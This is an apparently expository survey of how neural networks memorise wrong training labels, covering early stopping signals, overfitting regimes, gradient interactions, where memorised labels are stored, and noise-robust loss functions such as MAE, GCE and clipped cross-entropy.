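Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested whether early learning and memorisation remain distinct when most of the labels are wrong. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each noise rate. They also tested whether a measure called statistical complexity could mark the turning point between the two without clean labels. As they define it, statistical complexity is zero both when a prediction is spread evenly over the classes and when it is completely certain. With ten classes, it is highest when the top probability is about 0.76. Its average over the training images rises and then falls, and the peak might tell a practitioner when to stop training.

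The table gives the average epoch of each event under symmetric noise. "Memorised" means the network predicted the wrong label it was given.

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | 10% of wrong labels memorised | 50% memorised | 90% memorised | Complexity peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 5.7 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 19.8 |
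| 80% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 31.8 |

The two phases came in the same order at every noise rate, with test accuracy peaking before most of the memorisation. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the network assigned 83% of the mislabelled images to their true class at epoch 5. The complexity peak came before memorisation at 20% and 40% noise, but in the middle of it at 60% and 80%. Stopping training at the complexity peak lost less than half a percentage point of test accuracy at 20% and 40% noise, 31 points at 60% and 60 points at 80%.

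Under cross-entropy, a network that has learned the classes but memorised nothing should give its top class a probability of about 1 − η, where η is the noise rate. This is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at noise rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. At noise rates of 40% and above, average complexity peaked when the network's average confidence was about 0.6. At 60% or 80% noise, a network can reach that confidence only by memorising. Baygorrea and Gomes could not separate the effect of rising confidence from that of memorisation at these rates.

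Label Wave, a rule based on changes in the predictions, did much better. It counts how many training images change predicted class from one epoch to the next, and stops training when that number first reaches a low point. With its best settings, it lost about one percentage point or less at all four noise rates. So early learning does seem to be detectable at high noise, but the network's confidence is a poor way to detect it.

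The boundary between the phases is also less sharp than the usual description suggests. With 80% noise, the network took about 60 epochs to go from memorising 10% of the wrong labels to memorising 90%. Test accuracy began to fall several epochs before the network had memorised 10% of them, perhaps because the probabilities of the wrong labels were rising before the predicted classes changed. The order of events was similar with other optimisers and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, but all the runs used the same small architecture and artificial noise.

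Counting how often a network predicts the wrong labels can overstate memorisation when the noise has a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes also relabelled 40% of each digit as the next one, so that some 3s became 4s. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched 21% of the wrong labels, but it predicted the next digit nearly as often for correctly labelled images. The match rate would have been 19% if the network had learned nothing about which particular images were mislabelled. It had learned the pattern in the errors rather than memorising them.

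In the most extreme runs, every image had a wrong label, drawn evenly from the other nine digits. The labels still shared a pattern, since a 3 was never labelled "3". The network learned this pattern and scored 0.5% on the test set, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Early in training, a network learns whatever patterns many labels support, and these match the true classes only if the true label is the most common one.

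## How fitted wrong labels affect predictions on other inputs

A network that has memorised the label "dog" for one photograph of a cat will repeat the mistake on that photograph. The photograph isn't in the test set, so test accuracy falls only if fitting the wrong label also changes the predictions for other images.

### Copying a neighbour's label

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, so it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are two well-separated classes and a random fraction η of the training labels is wrong. The nearest neighbour of a new input almost always has the same true class, but its label is wrong with probability η. So the rule mislabels about a fraction η of new inputs. More data doesn't help, because a closer neighbour is just as likely to have a wrong label.

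A majority vote of the *k* nearest neighbours fails only if more than half of their labels are wrong. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives the general formula for large datasets, which is a binomial probability. For well-separated classes it gives these error rates on new inputs:

| Noise rate η | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours | 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
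| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | below 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

At 40% noise, it takes about a hundred neighbours to bring the error down to 2%.

A model can fit every wrong label in its training set and still predict well on other inputs. Nikolaou built one that stores its training set in a look-up table. For an input in the table, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote over many similar training examples. The vote doesn't fit the wrong labels, since most mislabelled examples are outvoted by their neighbours.

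Nikolaou compared this model with ordinary methods on artificial data, using 4,096 training examples and an average noise rate of 15%. All the methods fitted nearly every training label. The test labels were equally noisy, so no classifier could expect an error below 15%. The look-up model came within 0.1 percentage points of that limit, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, came within 0.5. The errors of the other methods were further above the limit, by 6.4 points for gradient boosting, 12.5 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 13.1 for a single decision tree.

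The amount of memorised noise can't explain these differences, because Nikolaou proved that every model that fits all its training labels stores the same amount of information about the noise in them. The methods differ in how much their predictions for new inputs depend on which labels happened to be wrong. To measure this, Nikolaou retrained each method on fresh samples and computed the entropy of its predictions for each new input. Out of a maximum of 1 bit, the average was 0.64 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.045 for the random forest.

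### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, catastrophic if it approaches the error of random guessing (1 − 1/K for K equally common classes), and tempered if it approaches a value in between.

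They worked out conditions for each case in kernel regression, which predicts numbers from a new input's similarity to the training examples. The similarity function, or kernel, has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, which roughly measure how easily the model can represent patterns, from broad ones to ones that change sharply between neighbouring inputs. A ridge penalty is an extra term in the loss that keeps the model from fitting the labels exactly.

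| Overfitting | Condition in kernel regression | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | a ridge penalty, or eigenvalues that shrink only slightly faster than 1/i | a neighbour vote with k growing like log n |
| Tempered | no ridge penalty, eigenvalues proportional to i^(−α) with α > 1 | the nearest-neighbour rule |
| Catastrophic | no ridge penalty, eigenvalues that shrink at least as fast as i^(−log i) | regression with exactly as many parameters as examples |

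In the tempered case, the mean squared error approaches ασ², where σ² is the noise variance and also the lowest possible error. In the catastrophic case, the error grows without limit. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations closely matched its results.

This pattern likely arises because a model with slowly shrinking eigenvalues can fit a wrong label with a narrow spike, which leaves its other predictions unchanged. If the eigenvalues shrink fast, the model can only fit the label by changing its function over a broad region, which alters its predictions on distant inputs.

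The excess error also depends on the number of input dimensions, *d*. For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ²/d. That is half the noise variance in two dimensions, but only 2% of it in fifty. Most proofs of benign overfitting rely on high dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such results for neural networks need many more dimensions than training examples. CIFAR-10 has far fewer dimensions than examples, with 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images.

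Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in real networks. They trained a wide residual network to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles until it fitted every label. As the training set grew, the plot of test error against the noise rate approached a straight line with a slope of about one. A network trained with 20% wrong labels would therefore be wrong on about 20% of new images, as the nearest-neighbour rule would be. Networks trained on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero error as the training set grew, even with considerable noise, when training stopped at the best epoch. All the datasets were of moderate size, and nobody has explained why the slope is close to one.

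### Can a network fit the errors without getting worse?

Mallinar and colleagues' results suggest that test error rises once a network starts fitting wrong labels, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found exceptions in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,400 of which showed automobiles with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after fitting all the random labels, and their error hardly rose afterwards.

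Boncoraglio and Zdeborová got a similar result when they randomly labelled cats and dogs instead of automobiles. This matters because automobiles look unlike cats and dogs, so a network may be able to fit their labels separately. The result was also similar when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy and added other common training techniques.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out how a model can fit wrong labels and still predict well on other inputs in kernel regression with many input dimensions, where the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. One part is linear and learns the rule that most labels follow. The other makes each training example more similar to itself than to any other input, so the model can fit a wrong label there without changing its predictions elsewhere. If this second part is too weak, fitting the wrong labels disturbs the rule, and stopping early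 gives a lower test error. If it is strong enough, test error keeps falling until the model fits every label. They don't know how a deep network would come to have a similar balance.

*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports the more familiar pattern for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with each label flipped with a probability between 10% and 60%. Validation accuracy rose and then fell, leaving the final network less accurate than networks from the middle of training. The two experiments differ in the number of classes, the amount of data and the noise rate, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. Even where early stopping doesn't help, the wrong labels may have done harm, because a network trained on correct labels might have been more accurate throughout training.

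### Opposed gradients

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues measured in detail how clean and mislabelled examples interact in a deep network. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to random wrong classes and trained a ResNet-9, a small residual network, for 50 epochs. In every epoch, they computed each layer's total gradient separately for the clean images and the mislabelled images.

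The summed gradients of the mislabelled and clean images were about equally long, although there were nine times as many clean images. Maini and colleagues concluded that a mislabelled image's gradient is about ten times as large as a clean image's. This is true of the average contribution to the sum, but not necessarily of individual gradients, since gradients within a group can partly cancel when added together. Even at a noise rate of 1%, the mislabelled images' sum was nearly as long as the clean images'.

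The total gradients from the clean and mislabelled images also pointed in nearly opposite directions. In every layer, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 for most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels. At a similarity of −0.75, if the two totals were equally long, adding the mislabelled images' gradient would make a small training step reduce the loss on the clean images by only a quarter as much. If the mislabelled images' total were more than a third longer than the clean images', the step would raise that loss.

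Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. They argued that clean examples have coherent gradients that reinforce one another, so the gradients of mislabelled examples are too weak to "interfere" with them even if training continues to the end. As evidence, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with half the labels randomised. The gradients of the correctly labelled images were more alike, and the network learned these images much faster.

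That supports the claim for early training, but not for later training, when the clean images have lost most of their weight. Maini and colleagues found that by then the mislabelled tenth of the images contributed as much to the gradient as all the others combined. Chatterjee and Zielinski concede in a footnote that wrong labels may have some coherence, and that test performance gets worse as the network learns them.

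The opposed gradients are weaker evidence of harm than they appear, because any two groups that make up a dataset have gradients of nearly equal length and opposite direction whenever the dataset's total gradient is close to zero. Maini and colleagues also compared typical images with a much smaller group of atypical ones, without adding label noise, and the two groups again contributed about equally. The gradients show that clean and mislabelled examples compete during training, but test accuracy is needed to tell whether predictions for new images suffer.

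### Where a network keeps the wrong labels

If memorised labels were stored in one part of a network, removing them might not affect other predictions. Earlier work had suggested that they were stored in the last few layers. Maini and colleagues tested this by replacing one layer's parameters in a fully trained network with those from an earlier epoch. For most layers, including the final ones, this hardly affected predictions on the mislabelled images, even when the earlier network had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. The layers that did matter varied between architectures and were largely the same ones that mattered for clean images.

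They then reset one layer to its initial random values, froze the rest and retrained that layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels at some point in the retraining. Because the retraining used none of those images, the other layers must already have contained the information. When the wrong labels didn't return, this didn't show that the other layers lacked the information, because the retrained layer might have settled on another solution.

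Experiments on individual neurons gave a clearer result. For 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images, Maini and colleagues switched off the most important neurons (whole channels in convolutional layers) one at a time until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about ten percentage points higher after they switched off the neurons for a mislabelled image than after they did so for a clean one. A memorised label thus seems to depend on a few neurons scattered across the layers, while a correct prediction depends on more of them.

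Maini and colleagues used this to design a training method called example-tied dropout. Some neurons are always active. Each training example also has a small set of its own neurons, which are active only when that example is in the mini-batch. After training, they switch off all the example-specific neurons. The table shows accuracy before and after this step, with 10% label noise. For the mislabelled images, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label.

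| Dataset | Clean training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the memorised labels raised test accuracy by 3.4 points, so they had affected predictions for new images. On SVHN, the network had memorised the wrong labels just as thoroughly, but removing them made almost no difference. Each comparison uses the same specially trained network with and without the memorised labels, so the gain over ordinary training could be larger or smaller.

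### Penalising memorisation

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) reduced memorisation during training instead. They gave every training image a second, meaningless label, drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities, and added an output layer to predict it from the network's features. Because these labels are unrelated to the image's class, the extra layer can predict them only if the features identify individual images. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of them correctly.

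Becker and colleagues discouraged this by penalising the features according to how well the extra layer could predict the random labels. When they trained the transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the class labels wrong, increasing the penalty made it fit fewer of the wrong labels, but it still fitted most of the correct ones. Test accuracy rose substantially and peaked at a penalty strength of 100,000. Without added label noise, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%.

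The penalty on the features could have helped for some other reason, such as keeping them small. To check, Becker and colleagues used ImageNet without added noise and drew new random labels in every epoch, which made them impossible to memorise. The improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that image-specific features were lowering accuracy. The experiment doesn't directly test how cross-entropy weights its examples, because the penalty changes the features but not the formula p − y. Standard techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, also reduced memorisation of the wrong labels and improved test accuracy by about as much as the penalty did.

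On CIFAR-100 without added noise, the same penalty lowered test accuracy for both a convolutional network and a transformer. Part of the reason may be that some test images are near-copies of training images, so memorising the training images improves accuracy. But the penalty also stopped helping on ImageNet when Becker and colleagues trained on only a small part of it, even though the network then memorised a larger share of the data. They suggest that when a kind of image has few examples, what a network learns from a single one may be the best basis it has for its predictions.

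### Rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) had already developed this idea into a theory. He uses "memorisation" for right labels as well as wrong ones. In his sense, a model memorises an example's label if it is much more likely to predict that label when the example is in the training set than when it isn't.

Suppose a dataset has thousands of ordinary cats and one hairless Sphynx, which looks so unlike the others that a network couldn't guess its class from them. If the network memorises the label "cat" for this photograph, it will probably recognise other Sphynxes too. How much this helps depends on how common Sphynxes are, which one photograph can't show. In a dataset of *n* images, a kind of image that makes up about 1/n of all images will often appear exactly once, but so will some of the many kinds that are far rarer. A model that ignores all one-off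 examples to avoid the useless ones therefore loses the useful ones too.

Feldman proved a lower bound on the cost:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model doesn't fit)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind of image that appears exactly once in the training set. Failing to fit these single examples raises the error rate substantially when the frequencies have a long tail, meaning that many rare kinds together make up a large share of the data. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where each kind's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is at least 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that fitted none of these examples would have an error rate about seven percentage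 points higher.

The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an annotator labelled the only Sphynx "dog", nothing else in the data would correct the mistake. Fitting the label is still the best policy as long as labels on such examples are more likely to be right than wrong. But if an ordinary cat is labelled "dog", the network can infer the right label from thousands of similar photographs, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and, as Feldman notes, can be harmful.

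Useful rare examples and mislabelled ones are hard to tell apart during training, because both start out badly fitted and cross-entropy gives both a large weight. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that both also strongly influence the model's predictions on those same examples. They differ in whether they help the model classify any other image correctly, which we can find out only by checking its predictions on other images. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorised rare examples may also help with new combinations of familiar features.

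How much the argument matters in practice depends on the dataset. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it may not carry over from theoretical settings to more typical data, and that at high noise rates the harm from memorising errors can outweigh the benefit. Becker and colleagues found direct support for the argument in a version of ImageNet where some classes have very few training images. A network trained with their penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 images.

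Maini and colleagues trained a network with example-tied dropout on CIFAR-10 with 10% added label noise, then switched off the example-specific neurons. The network forgot the wrong labels, but it also forgot about 9% of the training images whose labels had not been changed. Most of these were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Test accuracy still rose, so at this noise level forgetting wrong labels helped more than forgetting rare but correctly labelled examples hurt.

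## Losses that give badly fitted examples less weight

If cross-entropy makes networks reproduce wrong labels by giving badly fitted examples so much weight, then a loss that gives them less weight should do less harm. Researchers have designed many such losses. Most are useful tests of this explanation because they depend only on the label probability, so they change the size of each example's gradient with respect to the logits but not the formula for the Jacobian.

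The table compares the ten losses explained in the rest of this section, with p short for p_y. The last column gives the mislabelled example's share of the total weight in the earlier batch of ten, where the nine clean examples have a p_y of 0.95 and the mislabelled one has a p_y of 0.02. In plain gradient descent, multiplying a loss by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so weights can be compared within a row but not between rows.

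| Loss | Formula | Weight | p = 0.02 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 2(1 − p) | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 69% |
| MAE | 2(1 − p) | 4p(1 − p) | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 4% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | (1 − p^q)/q | 2p^q(1 − p) | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Truncated GCE, k = 0.5 | GCE, but constant for p ≤ k | 0 for p ≤ k, otherwise as GCE | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |
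| Improved MAE, T = 8 | no simple formula | exp(Tp(1 − p)) | 1.17 | 7.39 | 1.46 | 8% |
| Bi-tempered, t₁ = 0.2, t₂ = 1 | GCE with q = 0.8, minus (1 − Σ p_k^1.8)/1.8 | depends on all classes | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.013 | 50% |
| Partly clipped cross-entropy, τ = 10 | −log p, but a straight line for p ≤ 1/τ | 2(1 − p) · min(1, τp) | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 30% |
| Multi-class unhinged | mean logit − z_y | 2(1 − 1/K) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 10% |
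| α-MAE, α = 0.5 | mix of unhinged and MAE | 2(1 − α)(1 − 1/K) + 2αKp(1 − p) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 1.38 | 8% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | −(1 − p)² log p | 2(1 − p)²(1 − p − 2p log p) | 2.18 | 0.60 | 0.0007 | 99.7% |

The rows for the unhinged loss and α-MAE are for ten classes, and the bi-tempered row is for the case where all the remaining probability is on one class.

### The symmetry theorem

Mean absolute error (MAE) adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, which comes to 2(1 − p_y). The sum of this loss over all K labels an image could have is 2K − 2, whatever the network predicts. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if this sum is constant. (The name has nothing to do with symmetric noise.) They proved that symmetric noise does not change the minimiser of such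 a loss.

Let R(f) be the average loss of a classifier *f* on true labels, and R_η(f) its average loss on labels with symmetric noise. Then

R_η(f) = (1 − η) R(f) + η/(K−1) · E[Σ_{k≠y} L(f, k)]

= (1 − η) R(f) + η/(K−1) · (C − R(f))

= Cη/(K−1) + (1 − ηK/(K−1)) R(f)

The second line uses symmetry. The last line is a constant plus the clean loss times a factor that is positive as long as η is below (K−1)/K, so any classifier that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean loss. The proof doesn't require a flexible model, so it covers linear classifiers too.

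Differentiating the last line shows that, at every point in training, the average gradient under noise has the same direction as the gradient on clean labels but is shorter. With ten classes and 40% noise, it is 0.56 times as long.

The theorem guarantees that the noise leaves the classifier unchanged, but the classifier may still be poor, as it was with the unhinged loss on Long and Servedio's clean dataset. The theorem also applies to an average over all the labels annotators might give, so it doesn't rule out memorisation when each image has only one label. Ou and Zhang trained on MNIST at a constant learning rate and found that MAE, like cross-entropy, eventually overfitted the wrong labels.

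Ghosh and colleagues needed stricter conditions for asymmetric noise. The right label must be more common than any particular wrong one within each true class. The loss for a single label cannot exceed C/(K−1), which holds for MAE. Finally, the best classifier must have zero loss on clean data, which for MAE means being certain and correct about every image. They acknowledge that this last condition is restrictive.

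### Does MAE treat examples equally?

Zhang and Sabuncu explained MAE's robustness differently. Its gradient is proportional to ∇_θ p_y, without cross-entropy's factor of 1/p_y, so they concluded that MAE "treats every sample equally". Wang and colleagues disagreed, again because this argument leaves out the softmax. At the logits, the slope of the softmax adds a factor of p_y(1 − p_y), making the weight 4p_y(1 − p_y). The weight is largest when p_y is 0.5. It is about a thirteenth of that maximum when p_y is 0.02 and about a fifth when p_y is 0.95.

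So MAE gives equal weight to equal changes in probability, but not to all examples. One small training step barely changes the probability the model gives to a badly fitted example's label, and MAE does not compensate for this. In *Active Negative Loss*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) still use the older description, saying that MAE treats clean and noisy samples equally. That is true of the gradient with respect to the probabilities, but not with respect to the logits.

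The unhinged loss does weight examples equally. Its multi-class version is the average of all the logits minus the logit of the labelled class. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that it differs from MAE because it uses the logits directly, without a softmax. Zhang and Sabuncu had treated the two as the same. In the batch of ten, the unhinged loss gives the mislabelled example 10% of the weight, while MAE gives it 4%.

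To check whether such differences appear in real training, Ou and Zhang compared the average weights of clean and mislabelled images on CIFAR-10 under six losses. At the lowest of their three symmetric noise rates, a clean image had on average 0.39 times the weight of a mislabelled one under cross-entropy and 3.6 times under MAE. Noise lowered accuracy by 15 points under cross-entropy and by 2 under MAE. Accuracy generally fell less under losses with a higher ratio of clean to mislabelled weight, though not always. At the middle rate, a loss called AGCE had a higher ratio than a mixture of cross-entropy and MAE, but accuracy fell almost twice as much under AGCE.

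I would expect some of this correlation whatever caused the robustness, though, because the ratio is partly a result of robustness. A network that hasn't memorised the wrong labels gives them a low p_y, and under MAE a low p_y means a low weight. Ou and Zhang saw this feedback in the margins of mislabelled images, which fell steadily under robust losses but rose under cross-entropy.

### What MAE costs on clean data

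Zhang and Sabuncu also found that MAE has a serious drawback, because a network can learn much more slowly with it than with cross-entropy. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, using the Adam optimiser. MAE's best test accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.29%, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after 7 epochs.

Other groups found the same problem with clean labels. The table gives test accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. The networks and settings differ between columns, so accuracies are comparable only within a column.

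| Loss | Menon and colleagues | Ou and Zhang | Lemire Paquin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.6% | 71.0% | 77.3% |
| MAE | 12.1% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| GCE | 70.1% | 70.1% | 61.4% |
| Cross-entropy, ordinary clipping | 28.8% | | |
| Partly clipped cross-entropy | 66.2% | | |
| Multi-class unhinged | | | 74.7% |
| α-MAE | | | 74.0% |

GCE's low figure in the last column may come from the tuning. Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose every loss's settings on data with 80% symmetric noise and used the same settings for the clean runs.

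MAE fails by underfitting. In Ou and Zhang's runs, it fitted only 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, while the same network fitted nearly all of them with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, MAE came within about a point of cross-entropy. The number of classes matters because it determines p_y at the start of training, typically about 0.07 with ten classes and 0.006 with a hundred. Cross-entropy gives examples at both values nearly the maximum weight. MAE gives them weights of 0.26 and 0.024, so with a hundred classes training makes little progress before the learning rate decays.

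Raising the learning rate isn't an obvious cure. It would have to be about forty times higher to bring the starting weight up to MAE's maximum, which would be far too high for any example that reached a p_y of 0.5. Adam adjusts for the overall size of the gradient, which may be why Zhang and Sabuncu reached 38% when the others reached 10–17%. But Adam can't even out the weights within a batch. When p_y is small, MAE's weight is roughly proportional to it, so images that start with a slightly lower p_y get less weight and may fall further behind.

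Ou and Zhang tested the explanation by changing only the weight function. They either shifted or rescaled the margin Δ_y, on which MAE's weight depends, so that examples got a reasonable weight at the start of training regardless of the number of classes. In separate runs on clean CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose from 4% with ordinary MAE to 69% with the shift and 71% with the rescaling, about the same as with cross-entropy. This is strong evidence that the small starting weights caused MAE's low accuracy.

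Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, reached the same diagnosis by comparing the logits of an untrained network with the range in which each loss has a noticeable gradient. The two overlap with ten classes, but with a thousand they barely overlap for the bounded losses they examined. To fix this, they add a constant to the labelled class's logit during training, chosen so that the average p_y starts at 0.15 for any number of classes. This is mathematically the same as shifting the margin. With this change, MAE beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 even without label noise.

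Shifting can still give a mislabelled example too much weight, a problem that rescaling mostly avoids. Suppose there are a hundred classes, and both methods are set to give a typical example a starting weight of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. In the batch of ten, the shifted loss gives the mislabelled example 91% of the weight, more than cross-entropy does, because it moves the whole curve towards low label probabilities. The rescaled loss stretches the curve instead and gives the example 8%. In Ou and Zhang's experiments, rescaling also did better than shifting under label noise, by a wide margin at 40% symmetric noise.

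### Between cross-entropy and MAE

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy (GCE), (1 − p_y^q)/q, which approaches cross-entropy as *q* approaches 0 and equals half of MAE at *q* = 1. GCE multiplies each example's cross-entropy weight by p_y^q, and the resulting weight peaks at p_y = q/(1 + q). With their usual choice of *q* = 0.7, the peak is at 0.41. An example with a p_y of 0.02 then gets about 6% of its cross-entropy weight, while one with a p_y of 0.95 keeps 96%.

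GCE isn't symmetric unless q = 1, but its total over the possible labels stays within fixed limits, and Zhang and Sabuncu used this to bound the damage from symmetric noise. With ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, the classifier that minimises the loss on noisy labels has a loss on clean labels at most 0.11 above the lowest possible, where the maximum loss is 1.43. With q = 0.1, the bound is 5.6 and the maximum loss is 10, so the bound guarantees very little.

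With unlimited data, the probabilities that minimise GCE are proportional to the label probabilities raised to the power 1/(1 − q). For an image that is certainly a cat, with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the target for cat is 0.6 under cross-entropy and 0.998 under GCE with q = 0.7. A network trained with GCE can therefore keep becoming more confident in the true class long after cross-entropy would have started to reward memorisation. The drawback is that GCE also encourages overconfidence on ambiguous images. Even with clean labels, an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 94% for cat.

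Truncated GCE goes further and gives an example no weight when the network's probability for its label is below a threshold *k*, because the loss is constant there. Zhang and Sabuncu set *k* at 0.5. Applying this rule from the start of training would discard nearly the whole dataset, since an untrained network gives few labels a probability above 0.5. They therefore treated the decision to keep or drop each example as a separate variable, and alternated between training the network on the kept examples and revising the decisions.

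Wang and colleagues argued that MAE underfits because its weights vary too little from one example to another. Their improved MAE keeps the peak at a label probability of 0.5 but changes the weight to exp(Tp_y(1 − p_y)), with T = 8 in their main illustration. If label probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the weights would be 0.09 for MAE, 0.33 for cross-entropy and 4.55 for improved MAE.

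That explanation is weak. As p_y falls from 0.5 to 0.02, MAE's weight falls by a factor of 13 and improved MAE's by only 6. Ou and Zhang add that MAE underfits clean data too, so its problem can't be a failure to separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. Improved MAE does change the start of training. Its weight never drops below 1, so with a hundred classes a typical example starts at a seventh of the maximum weight, compared with a fortieth under MAE.

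With improved MAE, Wang and colleagues' network fitted nearly as many clean images as with cross-entropy, and far fewer wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, it fitted 96% of the clean images and 75% of the wrong labels with cross-entropy, 74% and 8% with MAE, and 93% and 6.5% with improved MAE. The improved loss is neither symmetric nor bounded, so a loss can be robust without meeting the symmetry theorem's conditions.

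The bi-tempered loss of Amid and colleagues looks similar but does something different. It has two "temperatures". The first, t₁, replaces the logarithm with

log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t)

which has a lower limit when *t* is below 1, so the loss has an upper one. The second, t₂, replaces the exponential in softmax with the inverse of the same function. When t₂ is above 1, probabilities fall off more slowly as a logit drops. With both at 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

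If t₂ stays at 1, the main term of Amid and colleagues' loss is GCE with q = 1 − t₁. Their formula also has a term that keeps the loss proper, so the best prediction is still the true label probability. At t₁ = 0, the whole loss is half the squared error on the probabilities.

Properness limits how far a loss can favour right labels over wrong ones. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives an image's true class a probability of 0.95. Under any strictly proper loss, the gradients must cancel if 95% of the labels on such images are right, so the gradient from each wrong label must be 19 times as large as that from each right one. This holds for both cross-entropy and the bi-tempered loss. The bi-tempered loss shrinks both gradients on images with confident predictions, relative to images with less confident ones, which helps with wrong labels far from the boundary. Because it shrinks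 both, the mislabelled example still has half the weight in the table, where the clean examples also have confident predictions.

### Clipping the right part of the gradient

Gradient clipping is a standard training technique that shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold. Developers usually clip the gradient of a whole mini-batch. This shortens the step but doesn't stop a few examples from dominating it, because every example's share stays the same. The mislabelled example in the batch of ten would still account for 69% of the gradient.

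Menon and colleagues showed that clipping each example's gradient separately isn't enough either. For a linear model, it amounts to replacing the loss with a straight line wherever its slope would exceed the threshold. Badly fitted examples then all get the same weight, which never falls towards zero, however badly they fit. The clipped loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it.

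The alternative that Menon and colleagues propose is to clip only the slope of the logarithm, 1/p_y, before multiplying by the slope of softmax. This gives a new loss:

L = −log p_y, if p_y is above 1/τ

L = log τ + 1 − τp_y, otherwise

This loss is cross-entropy when p_y is above the threshold and a rescaled MAE when it is below. As p_y approaches zero, softmax flattens out and the clipped factor can no longer compensate, so the example's weight falls to zero. The loss never exceeds log τ + 1, which is about 3.3 when τ is 10. Menon and colleagues proved that this bound limits the damage symmetric noise can do, as measured by this loss.

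They illustrated the difference with a one-parameter model of 10,000 easily separated points and 50 outliers. The outliers moved the best parameter from infinity to zero under both cross-entropy and its ordinarily clipped version, but hardly changed it under the partly clipped version. They drew only cautious conclusions about deep networks, which aren't linear and are usually trained on less extreme data. Their result shows that ordinary clipping cannot guarantee robustness, though it may still work in some cases.

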